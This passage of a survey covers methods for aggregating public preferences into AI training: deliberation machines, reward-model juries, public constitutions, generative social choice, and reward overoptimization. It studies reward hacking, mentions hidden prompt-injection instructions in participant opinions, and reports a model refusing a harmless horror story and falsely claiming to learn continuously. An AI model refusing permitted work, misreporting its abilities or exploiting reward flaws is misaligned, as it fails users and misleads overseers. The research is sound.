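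The machine's statements reflected minority opinions as well as the majority's. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and a text analysis estimated that their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statement and 0.36 in the revised one. The analysis is rough, since its estimates of people's positions had a correlation of only 0.64 with their own ratings. The researchers found similar levels of endorsement and a similar rise in agreement among 200 people who matched the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status.

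*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* points out that the machine infers people's preferences instead of asking for them. In these experiments, the real vote in step 3 limited the damage from bad predictions because participants could rank a poor statement last, but they could not choose a good statement that the simulated election had already rejected. Tessler, Evans and colleagues warn that predictions may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English, which would give those people less influence over the shortlist.

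### A few shared functions and a set of weights

The Habermas Machine knows a person only through a paragraph on the question at hand. A low-rank reward model describes a person's preferences across many questions with a short list of numbers. *LoRe* (2025) does this by learning a few reward functions that everyone shares and a weight for each person on each function. If *v*ₖ(*y*) is the score that shared function *k* gives to output *y*, and *w*ᵤₖ is the weight that person *u* puts on that function, the person's reward is

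*r*ᵤ(*y*) = Σ *w*ᵤₖ*v*ₖ(*y*), summed over the shared functions.

"Low-rank" means that the whole table of people's rewards can be built from a few functions. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026), training uses the Bradley–Terry formula to fit these rewards to each person's comparisons.

Suppose one shared function measures detail and the other measures caution, and three people want medical advice. Ana's weights are 1 for detail and 0 for caution. Ben's are −0.5 for detail, which he dislikes, and 1 for caution. Chen's are 0.6 and 0.5.

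| Answer | Detail | Caution | Ana's reward | Ben's reward | Chen's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full guide | 2 | 0 | 2.00 | −1.00 | 1.20 |
| Brief warning | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Balanced answer | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 1.32 |

Each person has a different favourite. The balanced answer beats each of the others by two votes to one, although only Chen ranks it first. The model also estimates how firm these preferences are. Ana's reward for the guide is 0.8 higher than her reward for the balanced answer, so the model predicts that she would choose the guide over the balanced answer 69% of the time.

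In practice, the shared functions have no names such as "detail", and a developer may struggle to say what they measure. LoRe also requires each person's weights to be zero or more and to add up to one, so the model could not represent Ben's dislike of detail with these two functions. It would need another function that rewarded brevity.

For a new person, only the weights have to be learned. Suppose Dana prefers the brief warning to the full guide, and the balanced answer to the brief warning. If she answered without error, the first choice means that she puts more weight on caution than on detail, and the second means that her weight on detail is at least two thirds of her weight on caution. Two comparisons are therefore enough to determine the balance between her weights fairly closely.

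*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) cites *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) as finding that as few as ten comparisons are enough to estimate a person's weights on the shared reward functions. The cited method chooses each new comparison based on how uncertain the estimates of those weights still are. Ten choices between two outputs can distinguish at most 1,024 kinds of people, or about three levels for each weight if there are six functions. That is enough for a rough profile if good shared functions have already been learned from a much larger dataset.

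Comparisons may not always be necessary. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) tested several ways to pick the best of 64 outputs for a user. A ranker that used only existing text about the user, such as past reviews, did about as well as a strong reward model fitted to the user's comparisons. However, the test measured how much an output's wording overlapped with a reference text, which is a poor guide to what someone would want on a moral or political question.

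### The three stages of Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment

Freedman uses low-rank reward models as jurors. Her method, Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment (APA), is meant to keep a model from holding on to the values of the period in which people trained it. As an illustration, she imagines that researchers had succeeded in building AI in 1956 and that the world still used a system with their values. APA has three stages:

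1. **Personal reward models.** Many annotators compare outputs, and training learns the shared functions together with each annotator's weights.
2. **Voting.** For each request, a language model writes a varied set of candidate responses. A jury of personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the response that the user sees.
3. **Updating the jury.** Later, new people answer a small selection of the original questions. The shared functions stay fixed, and logistic regression, a standard statistical method, estimates the newcomers' weights. They can then serve on juries.

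The third stage takes little compute because it doesn't change the language model or the shared functions. As with jury learning, whoever runs the system still has to choose the jury's composition.

### Juries from three centuries

Nobody has comparisons from future annotators, so Freedman tested the method on simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. She used six moral concerns from a psychological questionnaire as the shared functions instead of learning them from data. The concerns were care, equality, proportionality (reward according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity. She chose the typical weights by hand. For example, three quarters of the 16th-century annotators were "traditionalists" who put high weights on authority and purity and a negative weight on equality.

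The method estimated each simulated annotator's weights from 20 comparisons. Freedman then checked how often the estimated and true weights put two new responses in the same order. This agreement was 0.91 for the 16th century, 0.86 for the 20th and 0.90 for the 21st, where guessing would give 0.5. These are good results for 20 comparisons, but the simulated annotators had exactly the kind of preferences that the method assumes. Real people have concerns outside the six and may contradict themselves in ways the method doesn't assume.

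Next, 30-person juries voted on ten responses to each of three questions, about women's rights, marriage and witchcraft. Freedman drew each type of jury 200 times and recorded the most frequent winner under four voting rules. Juries from a single century had the same winner under every rule in 7 of 9 cases. Juries with ten people from each century did so in only 1 of 3. The mixed juries' most frequent winners were:

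| Question | Plurality and instant runoff | Borda count and Copeland's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Should women have the same rights as men? | No, because God put men in charge | Give women the vote in orderly steps, since they earned it in the war |
| Should the husband be head of the household? | Yes, he rules it as a king rules his realm | Yes, he has earned the final word but should listen |
| Should the state punish accused witches? | Yes | Yes |

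Freedman suggests that the voting rule may matter more when jurors are diverse. The evidence is thin, as there were only three mixed cases, and she says the experiment is too small for general conclusions. In her results, 20th-century jurors also disagreed with each other nearly as much as mixed jurors did. The average correlation between two jurors' rankings was 0.08 or 0.09 for 20th-century juries and 0.01 to 0.06 for mixed ones. Yet on all three questions, the 20th-century juries had the same winner under every rule. The only two single-century cases in which the winner depended on the rule came from 21st-century juries, whose jurors agreed with each other much more.

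How much the voting rule matters therefore seems to depend on which responses compete, how much the jurors disagree, and the pattern of their disagreements. In both 21st-century exceptions, the competing winners took the same side of the question, so the rule affected the argument more than the answer. With the mixed jury, the rule determined whether the winning response supported giving women the vote.

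The 20th-century juries also voted to punish witches under every rule, a result that reflects the invented weights more than actual 20th-century views. Freedman acknowledges that the winners chosen by fairly uniform groups largely follow from how she specified the groups. The experiment shows that the parts of the method work together, but it cannot show what any real population would choose.

### When candidates are near-duplicates

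A language model asked for ten responses often repeats some of them in different words. Suppose 17 of 30 jurors prefer answer A and 13 prefer answer B. If the model writes two versions of A, A's supporters may split 9 to 8 between them. B then wins under plurality voting with 13 votes. Instant runoff eliminates the version with 8 votes and transfers those votes to the other version, so A wins 17 to 13.

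The Borda count has the opposite weakness, in that adding one answer can help another, as the short answer helped the medium one in the earlier example. If the model writes a second, slightly worse version of B and every juror ranks it just below the first, B beats A by 43 points to 34. Instant runoff eliminates the copy, which nobody ranks first, and still elects A.

Voting theorists call this property independence of clones, and Freedman prefers instant runoff because of it. The Schulze method has it too. Copeland's rule would elect A in both examples, but near-duplicates can change its result when the majorities form a cycle. The guarantee applies only if every juror ranks the copies next to each other. Reward models may rank them apart when a change of wording affects their scores.

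Instant runoff can also eliminate a good compromise. In a jury of 13 people like Ana, 12 like Ben and 5 like Chen, the balanced answer would beat the full guide by 17 to 13 and the brief warning by 18 to 12. But only five jurors rank it first, so instant runoff removes it and then elects the full guide. The Schulze method would elect the balanced answer. Something similar may have happened with Freedman's mixed juries, where instant runoff favoured the harder line on women's rights and marriage. The Schulze method also handles near-duplicates, so choosing instant runoff over it needs another justification, such as that it is easier to explain.

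### How far the jury can fall behind

If people's values keep changing, a jury recruited over several years will be partly out of date. Freedman proposes a sliding window, in which the jury consists of everyone recruited in the last *ω* rounds. She proves a limit on the tracking error, which is the distance between that jury's values and the current population's.

The proof represents each person by the direction of their weights, since doubling all of someone's weights leaves their ranking unchanged. The distance between two populations is the average distance that people in one would have to move to match the other. If this distance grows by at most *δ* per round, then

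tracking error ≤ estimation error + sampling error + (*ω* − 1)*δ*/2.

Estimation error comes from getting jurors' weights wrong, and sampling error from having a limited number of jurors. The last term accounts for outdated jurors and is 0.04 when *δ* = 0.02 and the window is five rounds. A shorter window reduces this term but leaves fewer jurors, which usually increases the sampling error. Under the general result that Freedman cites, halving the sampling error with six shared functions could take about 32 times as many jurors.

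The limit assumes a known maximum rate at which values change, but nobody can be sure of that rate in advance. It also assumes that the shared functions stay fixed. If people begin to care about something that none of the functions measures, new weights cannot express it, and the tracking error will not include it. A small tracking error also does not guarantee the right winner, because a slight change in the jury can reverse a close vote.

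### Choosing an output or training on the verdict

Bakker's, Tessler's and Freedman's systems all select from finished outputs. A developer could also use the jury's verdicts as training data, for example by pairing the winning response with a losing one for DPO. The policy would then learn to write the kind of response that juries choose, and the system would not need to hold a vote for each request.

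Selection takes more compute for each request, since the model has to generate 16 outputs to deliver one. Predicting the votes can also take a lot of compute. Bakker and colleagues' reward model runs once for each pairing of a candidate with a person's opinion, which means 80 runs for five people and 16,000 for a thousand. A low-rank model processes each candidate once and then computes a short sum for each juror, so a large jury takes little more compute than a small one. A policy trained on the verdicts avoids this extra computation, but it needs more training whenever the jury or voting rule changes. With selection, the developer can make such a change immediately. Bakker and colleagues chose selection partly for this flexibility, and they cite work in which it did as well as reinforcement learning or better.

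Selection is also easier to audit than training. The developer can keep every juror's predicted ranking, check the count, and find out whether another jury would have chosen differently. Training keeps the verdicts only as small changes to the policy's parameters. But even a correct count can give the wrong result if the predictions are wrong. Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest showing participants the model's predictions of their views during a deliberation so that they can correct them.

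The main weakness of selection is that the jury can only choose from the responses the model generates. If 5% of the model's responses would suit the jury, a set of 16 has a 56% chance of containing at least one. If only 1% would, the chance falls to 15%. Under any voting rule, picking one of 16 samples can make a response at most 16 times more likely. Training can increase a response's probability by much more. In the earlier example of a policy that learned to copy, a small difference in reward multiplied the odds by 148.

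Whoever controls the candidates therefore has a good deal of control over the result. The Habermas Machine removed exact duplicates but had no other way to ensure that its candidates covered the group's views. Freedman asked for responses that varied along moral dimensions she had picked in advance. *Habermolt* (2026) spreads this control more widely by giving each participant an AI agent that can add a candidate statement if it finds that an important position is missing. All the agents then rank the candidates, and the Schulze method picks the winner.

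### Whether juries resist reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high reward through a flaw in the reward model, without doing what people wanted. Freedman argues that a jury may make this harder. A policy that exploits a flaw in one juror's reward model would still have to score well with the other jurors' models, and an auditor could spot responses that only a few jurors ranked highly. She did not test this, because her experiment used a fixed set of candidate responses and trained no policy against the jury.

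The argument for low-rank jurors in particular is open to doubt because their reward models are built from the same few functions. Suppose the function for caution gives high scores to any response with the words "consult a doctor". Every juror with a positive weight on caution would then overrate such responses, and adding more such jurors would not help. Thirty jurors who share six functions therefore provide far fewer than thirty independent checks. The median across juries in jury learning has the same limitation when the model makes the same mistake about a comment for every juror.

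Selection itself probably offers some protection, because a policy that isn't trained on the verdicts can't learn to exploit the flaw from them. A flawed response can still win if it is among the 16. A useful test would be to train one policy against a pooled reward and another against a jury, then ask the real annotators how far each had drifted from what they wanted.

### Juries of people and panels of models

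Developers also use panels of language models as judges. Several models score or compare the same outputs, and a rule such as majority vote combines their answers. A panel works much like a jury of reward models, but its votes depend on the models' training and instructions and need not match anyone's view. In APA, each juror's vote is a prediction about a particular person, who could in principle say whether it is right.

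Data from real people can clearly improve such predictions. Tessler, Evans and colleagues report that the Habermas Machine's reward model, which was small and old but trained on participants' rankings, outperformed a much larger general-purpose model without that training. The larger model dates from 2024, so newer models may have narrowed the gap.

Agreement within a panel is also weak evidence that its members are right. Freedman had two separate instances of Claude Opus 5 rate how strongly each response upheld the six moral concerns, and their ratings were identical 93% of the time. Two copies of the same model are likely to share their mistakes, so this shows that the ratings are consistent but not that people would agree with them. Her experiment used these ratings to describe the responses and the simulated annotators' weights to decide the votes, so a mistake in the ratings would have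 reached every juror.

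## Turning public votes and principles into a training signal

The methods described so far, including Democratic Preference Optimization, learn from people's judgments of particular comments or outputs. But people often state their wishes in general terms, such as that a chatbot should be impartial. Training needs a label or reward for each output, so a person or a model still has to decide which of two answers is more impartial.

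In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on public input into technology, went through the whole process with about 1,000 Americans. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, believe the result was the first language model trained on principles collected from the public. Their account also shows how many of the decisions the public did not make:

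| Step | What the public decided | What others decided |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting | Nothing | Researchers set the entry requirements |
| Proposing rules | Participants submitted 1,127 statements | Researchers wrote the first 21 and removed about three quarters of the total |
| Voting | Participants cast 38,252 votes | Researchers chose the scoring rule and the cut-off |
| Writing the constitution | Nothing | Researchers merged and reworded the statements |
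| Judging outputs | Nothing | A language model applied the principles to prompts the researchers supplied |

### Voting on rules for a chatbot

The participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own for others to vote on. Governments, including Taiwan's, have used it for national policy.

A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who matched the US population on age, gender, income and geography, but not race. The researchers admitted only people who had recently both read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter attracted more spam. They defend the filter by noting that 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. Probably far fewer had both read about it and discussed it, so the sample represents interested Americans better than Americans in general.

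Participants had to vote on 30 statements before adding one, and cast about 38 votes each. Huang and colleagues give 34 per person, but that is the number of votes per submitted statement. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements. For instance, they rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to do so.

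Huang and colleagues think the 21 opening statements they wrote, out of 275 in total, probably made little difference. However, at least nine of the 75 principles in the final constitution closely follow one of those 21. Participants did vote for these statements, and might have proposed similar ones anyway.

### Choosing what both groups support

Polis sorts participants into opinion groups by placing people who vote alike near each other on a map and then looking for clusters. It found two groups here, one nearly twice the size of the other. The researchers ranked statements by "group-aware consensus", which multiplies the share of each group that agrees. Two statements with the same overall support can get quite different scores:

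| | Larger group agrees | Smaller group agrees | Overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First statement | 90% | 85% | 88% | 0.77 |
| Second statement | 98% | 70% | 88% | 0.69 |

The cut-off was 0.723, so only the first would enter the constitution. The researchers got this number by taking the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in the constitution Anthropic already used. They wanted the two documents to be similar in length so the existing training procedure would work on both.

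*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. Multiplying the shares protects the smaller of the two groups, but not a minority spread across both. If 5% of each group reject a statement and everyone else agrees, the statement scores 0.90 and easily gets in, even if those 5% are the only people it affects.

The scores are also uncertain because each of the 275 statements received at most about 139 votes on average, perhaps 49 of them from the smaller group. An approval rate of 85% among 49 people has a margin of error of ten percentage points, so chance probably decided which statements near the cut-off were included. Huang and colleagues published the votes, so anyone could measure the effect of chance by resampling the participants and counting how many principles change.

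The rule also leaves out the questions on which people disagree most. A statement putting the common good above individual rights and another putting individual liberty above collective welfare both failed for lack of consensus between the groups, so the constitution has no principle on which should take priority. Huang and colleagues found little polarisation overall and suggest that public input could transcend partisan divides, but people easily agree on statements like "The AI should be kind".

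### From a constitution to a reward

Next, the researchers merged overlapping statements so that an idea would not count for more just because several people had submitted it independently. Ten statements about bias and objectivity, for example, became four principles. The researchers also reworded the statements as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful."

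They then used Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method for training on written principles. A model writes two responses to a prompt, and a language model picks the one that better fits a principle. A reward model then learns from these choices. In the original version, the software picks a principle at random for each comparison, so the "least scary" principle has as much influence as the one against endorsing torture, slavery or cruelty.

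The judge compared only responses to prompts from a dataset meant to provoke harmful answers. For helpfulness, the researchers used the same existing human comparisons for both constitutions. A principle such as "most creative" could therefore affect training only through responses to harmful prompts, where creativity rarely matters. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that prompts tailored to the public's principles might have worked better.

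### What the public constitution changed

The researchers trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's standard one, and kept everything else the same, including the random seed. People then compared the models' responses in conversation. The last two rows give the models' Elo ratings. A model with a 22-point lead is one whose responses people prefer about 53% of the time.

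| | Public constitution | Standard constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language and knowledge test | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics test | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |

Huang and colleagues call the models equivalent, although the standard model's lead on harmlessness barely reached statistical significance. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, and the improvement was especially large for disability, which only the public constitution mentions.

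The public model's answers to opinion surveys were two to three points *less* representative of Americans, whatever their politics. The researchers think this is because the model declined to give an opinion more often, in line with the public's wish for impartiality. People may well prefer a chatbot that stays out of politics to one that shares their views. Declining to answer could also explain some of the reduction in bias, because the bias test uses questions that give too little information to answer, and a model that doesn't guess scores well.

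Some responses look less like what voters had in mind. When asked for a very scary story about death, the public model refused, while the standard model wrote one. Huang and colleagues connect the refusal to the principle "least scary", but nobody had asked the voters whether it should apply to someone who wants a horror story. When asked whether it could learn new things, the public model answered "Absolutely!" and claimed to be continuously improving, while the standard model correctly said it couldn't. The public had voted for responses that indicate learning from mistakes, and a model can satisfy that by claiming to learn. The claim also goes against the constitution's principles about honesty, and the researchers had left the model to resolve such conflicts. They wrote these prompts to bring out differences between the models, so the examples don't show how common such failures are.

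### Tying values to situations

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) argues that the public's principles are too vague to guide a model. The paper unfairly cites "The AI should not give advice" as an example, since participants rejected that statement. But the constitution does include the phrases "most acceptable" and "has the most good qualities", which give a judge almost no guidance.

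They propose asking people about particular situations. Their method, first called Democratic Fine-Tuning, works as follows:

1. Participants see a request that someone might send to a chatbot, such as a Christian girl asking for advice about an abortion.
2. A chatbot interviews each of them about what matters in answering it, and writes the result on a "values card".
3. Participants look at pairs of cards and say which value is wiser for that situation.
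4. The software combines these answers into a "moral graph", in which each link runs from one card to a wiser one in a stated situation.

Klingefjord and colleagues define a value as something a person uses to choose and cares about for its own sake. Someone picking a restaurant for dinner with an old friend might look for one that is open and intimate, but only intimacy counts as a value. For the abortion request, one participant's card was about whether the answer encourages the girl to make her own choice without imposing any other agenda, and another was about whether it helps her find people with more life experience. A judge can check a response against either card more easily than against "freedom" or "tradition".

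In a trial with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three divisive requests, 89.1% of participants felt that the process represented them well. A similar share thought the final graph was fair, even if other participants didn't vote for their own value as the wisest. Values from women who had sought advice about abortion often ranked at the top, although nobody had labelled these women experts.

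These are good signs for the method's legitimacy, but participants judged the process and the graph, not a model's answers. Klingefjord and colleagues left training for later work. Klingefjord's funding proposal, *Wise AI*, describes a plan to fine-tune an open model on a moral graph and have crowdworkers evaluate it, but the project's final report contains no results. A graph built from three requests also offers little guidance for other situations until somebody decides which are similar enough to use the same values.

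### A slate of statements with a guarantee

The Habermas Machine looks for one statement that a whole group can accept. Generative social choice instead produces a slate of statements, which may contradict each other, so that each represents an equal share of the population. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) prove in *Generative Social Choice* that the slate will be representative if a language model can perfectly predict how any participant would rate any statement and always find the best possible statement for a group.

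Suppose 100 people write down their opinions and the slate has room for five statements. The process searches for the statement whose 20th-highest rating is as high as possible, assigns it to the 20 people who rate it highest, and sets those people aside. It then repeats this with the remaining 80 people until the slate is full.

The guarantee, called balanced justified representation, is that no 20 people can all rate the same statement 5 or higher while each is assigned a statement they rate below 5. The same holds for any other rating. If such a group existed, all 20 would have been available when the process first assigned a statement to any of them. It could then have chosen a statement that 20 people rated at least 5, so everyone assigned to the statement it did choose, including that first member, must have rated it at least 5. This contradicts the assumption that every member was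 assigned a statement they rated below 5. The protection is fairly weak, however, because it holds as long as one of the 20 is satisfied.

Real language models only approximate the two abilities. GPT-4o's predicted ratings were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale, and it put 86.7% of pairs with different ratings in the right order. Nobody can check whether it has found the best of all possible statements. The prompt also has to hold everyone's opinions, which is impossible for a large population. Fish and colleagues prove that a model that sees at most an eighth of participants at a time needs exponentially many attempts in the worst case. But if people's opinions follow a limited number of patterns, a random sample is enough, and its size does not depend on the size of the population.

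Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia's *Generative Social Choice* (2025) gives a version of the guarantee that allows for imperfect predictions. As the model's errors grow, the guarantee permits neglected groups to be larger and more dissatisfied. The new version of the method also limits the slate's total length, and gives about nine tenths of the words to a view held by nine people in ten. It outperformed four simpler methods on drug reviews and a Polis discussion.

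Fish and colleagues tested the original process on abortion policy. They generated a slate of five statements from 100 Americans' opinions, then asked 100 other people to rate the statements and matched each person to one. Of the 100 raters, 84 said their matched statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". When GPT-4o simply read all the opinions and wrote five statements, the figure was 78, so most of the success came from having five statements and a capable model.

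A slate describes public opinion but doesn't specify what a chatbot should do. In this trial, three of the five statements supported abortion rights, one opposed them and one was mixed. A developer could have a judge apply one of the five at random to each comparison, which would give each fifth of the population equal influence over the labels. But a single reward model fitted to those labels would again combine the conflicting views into a single score.

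### Measuring what gets lost

More specific principles are easier to apply to particular cases. *C3AI* (2025) cites earlier research in which a few general principles about the good of humanity made a model fairly harmless, while specific ones gave finer control. To test how vague a principle is, researchers could show pairs of responses to the people who voted for it and ask which response fits it better. If voters often disagree with each other, the principle is too vague. If they agree with each other but not with the AI judge, the judge is misapplying the principle.

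Even a precise principle may come from people who were thinking of only a few situations. Researchers could test whether participants' input applies more widely by using it to build a constitution or moral graph on some topics, then asking participants to evaluate outputs on other topics. A large drop in their agreement with the judge would mean the input does not generalize to those topics.

Polis votes record how many people support a statement but not how much they care about it, and Huang and colleagues gave all statements the same weight. They mention weighting principles by consensus score, but this would favour popular principles, which may not be the ones people care about most. Participants could instead set the weights by dividing 100 points among the principles. A judge would then label the same pairs of responses with and without those weights, and participants could decide the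 cases where the labels differ. This would show how much the weights matter before anyone pays for training.

Whoever rewrites or summarises the public's statements can add their own views. Huang and colleagues had two or three people work independently and settle differences by consensus, which catches individual slips but not assumptions the whole team shares. Fish and colleagues had GPT-4o summarise participants' opinions before it wrote the slate, then checked the result with new people. A more direct test would give the same votes to several teams and several language models, have each write a constitution, and use every version to label the same responses. Because the votes are the same, any differences in the labels would come from the writers or from how their wording affects the judge.

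Organised groups are a greater danger when anyone can join a vote. Suppose a statement has 90% support in the larger group, and 42 of the 49 voters in the smaller group agree with it, for a score of 0.77. If four newcomers vote like the smaller group on everything else but reject this statement, its score falls to 0.90 × 42/53 = 0.71, below the cut-off. Requiring strong support from both groups protects the smaller one, but it also makes blocking a statement much easier than getting one accepted.

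Recruiting through a survey company makes a coordinated voting campaign harder, and the 30-vote minimum reduced the number of nonsense statements, but neither prevents such a campaign. Researchers could add fake voters to the published data and count how many it takes to change the constitution. For generative social choice, Fish and colleagues warn that a participant could hide instructions to the language model in a written opinion. They suggest a final vote in which people compare the slate with statements written by other participants. The organisers would adopt the slate only if it still met the guarantee.

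### OpenAI's public input on its Model Spec

People may endorse a principle and then prefer a response that breaks it. Participants in Huang and colleagues' study voted on rules but never saw outputs, so the study could not detect such conflicts. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a project that started with people's choices among outputs and compared them with written rules.

About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where the ideal answer is debatable. They ranked four responses to each prompt and explained their rankings. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same responses using the Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. People's rankings agreed with the model's about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and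 conspiracy theories.

The 80% measures agreement with the Spec only indirectly. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influences how the model interprets the document, so the model might have agreed with people nearly as often without reading the Spec. Running the model with no Spec, or with an altered one, would show how much the document contributes. The participants also never voted on the Spec's rules. Asking the same people to judge responses and vote on rules would show how often their choices conflict with their own principles.

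OpenAI looked for changes to the Spec in two ways. A reasoning model examined the disagreements, proposed new wording and tested whether it improved agreement with people's rankings. Separately, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals. The researcher noticed that participants would want the model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. However, reading every response by hand becomes impractical as the number of participants grows.

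OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, deferring others and rejecting the rest. Reviewers also considered safety policy, products already in development and risks that participants had not been asked about, such as mass political persuasion. OpenAI was less likely to change more fundamental rules. The project looked for preferences participants shared and left their disagreements for future research.

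OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant. It published their rankings as a dataset but did not report training a model on them. The adopted changes may still have affected later models, since OpenAI uses the Model Spec as a framework for training and evaluation, according to its *Our approach to the Model Spec*. To measure any effect, OpenAI could train one copy of a model on the old wording and another on the new, then have the original participants compare the two models' answers without knowing which model gave which.

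## Checking whether the finished model follows the people asked

A developer can choose annotators well, train on their judgments without bugs, and still end up with a model those annotators would reject. Training scores will not show this because they all derive from judgments the developer already has, so the developer has to go back to people and ask them to judge the finished model.

### Three errors that look alike

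When people dislike an output that the reward model scored highly, there are three possible reasons:

- Elicitation error: the annotators' judgments did not match what they wanted. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, recall a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball.
- Prediction error: the reward model, or the model of each juror, misreads the judgments.
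- Exploitation: training or selection finds outputs that the predictor overrates.

Each calls for a different repair, and a developer can tell them apart by comparing judgments.

| Comparison | What a large gap suggests |
|---|---|
| People's quick judgments and their judgments after checking the facts | Elicitation error |
| Predicted and new human judgments of the starting model's outputs | Prediction error |
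| Predicted and new human judgments of the trained policy's outputs | Exploitation, if the gap is wider than for the starting model |

Suppose the reward model picks the same output as a person in 74% of pairs from the starting model, but in only 60% of pairs from the trained policy. Part of this drop may be harmless, because a trained policy's outputs resemble each other and are harder to rank. The developer can check by having two people judge each pair. If they agree on 75% of the starting model's pairs and 73% of the trained policy's, the trained policy's pairs are only slightly harder to rank, and most of the drop comes from the reward model.

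### How the reward rises and then falls

Overoptimization means training so hard against a predictor that the results get worse by the standard it was meant to predict. Measuring this with people would take a very large number of comparisons, so Gao and colleagues instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of outputs. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimized against the smaller models and tracked how the gold model scored the resulting outputs.

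The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the small model's own score kept climbing. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. When the system picks the best of *n* outputs, the gold reward follows

*R* = *d*(*a* − *bd*),

and when reinforcement learning trains the policy, it follows

*R* = *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*).

Here *a* sets how fast the reward rises and *b* how strongly overoptimization pulls it down. With invented values of *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.25, the first formula gives:

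| Outputs to choose from | KL divergence | *d* | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| About 150 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| About 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
| About 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

Choosing from 22,000 outputs is then no better than choosing from six. Under the second formula, the reward peaks at *d* = exp(*a*/*b* − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to 60,000, which makes it more credible than a curve fitted afterwards. They think the gold score falls, instead of just levelling off, mainly because of outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Independent random noise in the reward model's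 scores would not cause a fall. If the noise had the same variance as the gold score, an output scoring 2 points above average would really be 1 point above average, so the gain would be half what it seemed but would never become a loss.

A KL penalty did not improve the gold reward at any given distance from the starting model. It acted like stopping training earlier, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. A more important limit for checking a finished system is that the gold model's labels were correct by definition. The experiment could therefore measure how far a policy drifts from the source of a reward model's labels, but not elicitation error, the gap between those labels and what people want.

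### What later experiments found

Those measurements used GPT-3 models, but later papers found the same pattern in systems without a separate reward model and in systems whose rewards are not learned. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and related methods well, with GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the reward came from written grading criteria. On medical questions unlike the training set, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score used as the reward kept rising to 72%.

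The curve does not always rise and then fall, however. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model whose scores are all too high by the same amount still ranks outputs perfectly, so choosing the output with the highest score does no harm. The paper also cites work that found other patterns under different conditions, including steady improvement and immediate decline. Developers therefore have to measure the curve for their own system.

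More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the gain that *M* comparisons can support when the policy's KL divergence is at most *K*. The gain grows roughly with

√min(log *M*, *K*).

Once *K* exceeds about log *M*, moving further from the starting model brings no more benefit and risks overoptimization. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log *M* by only 40%. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, this formula closely fitted the best achievable gain. With the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted about as well, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact formula. The experiments used no human raters, and selected or reweighted a fixed model's outputs without training a policy.

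Testing the predictor on a fixed set of examples can also mislead. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing policies with language models as judges. Some judges wrote out their reasoning before choosing the better story, and others only gave a verdict. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed test set, but the verdict-only judges produced policies with higher peak gold ratings in seven of eight matched comparisons.

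In one run with a reasoning judge, the policy's gold rating peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by step 460. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means the peak version would score higher with the gold model in about 85% of comparisons. A policy trained with a version of the same judge that had not yet learned anything about the task finished at 542. Raychev and colleagues caution that the two kinds of judge also had different training, and that the gold model had learned from Reddit votes. A follow-up with a different gold judge was inconclusive.

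Human ratings can help forecast the effect of gentle optimization. In *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) used several people's ratings of the same items. They estimated two numbers, *A* and *B*, from some of the items, then used *Ad* + *Bd*² to predict how much people would gain on the remaining items if a given score were optimized. This formula has the same form as Gao and colleagues' formula for choosing the best of *n*, and it predicted the gain better than simpler methods, such as one that used only the ratings' reliability.

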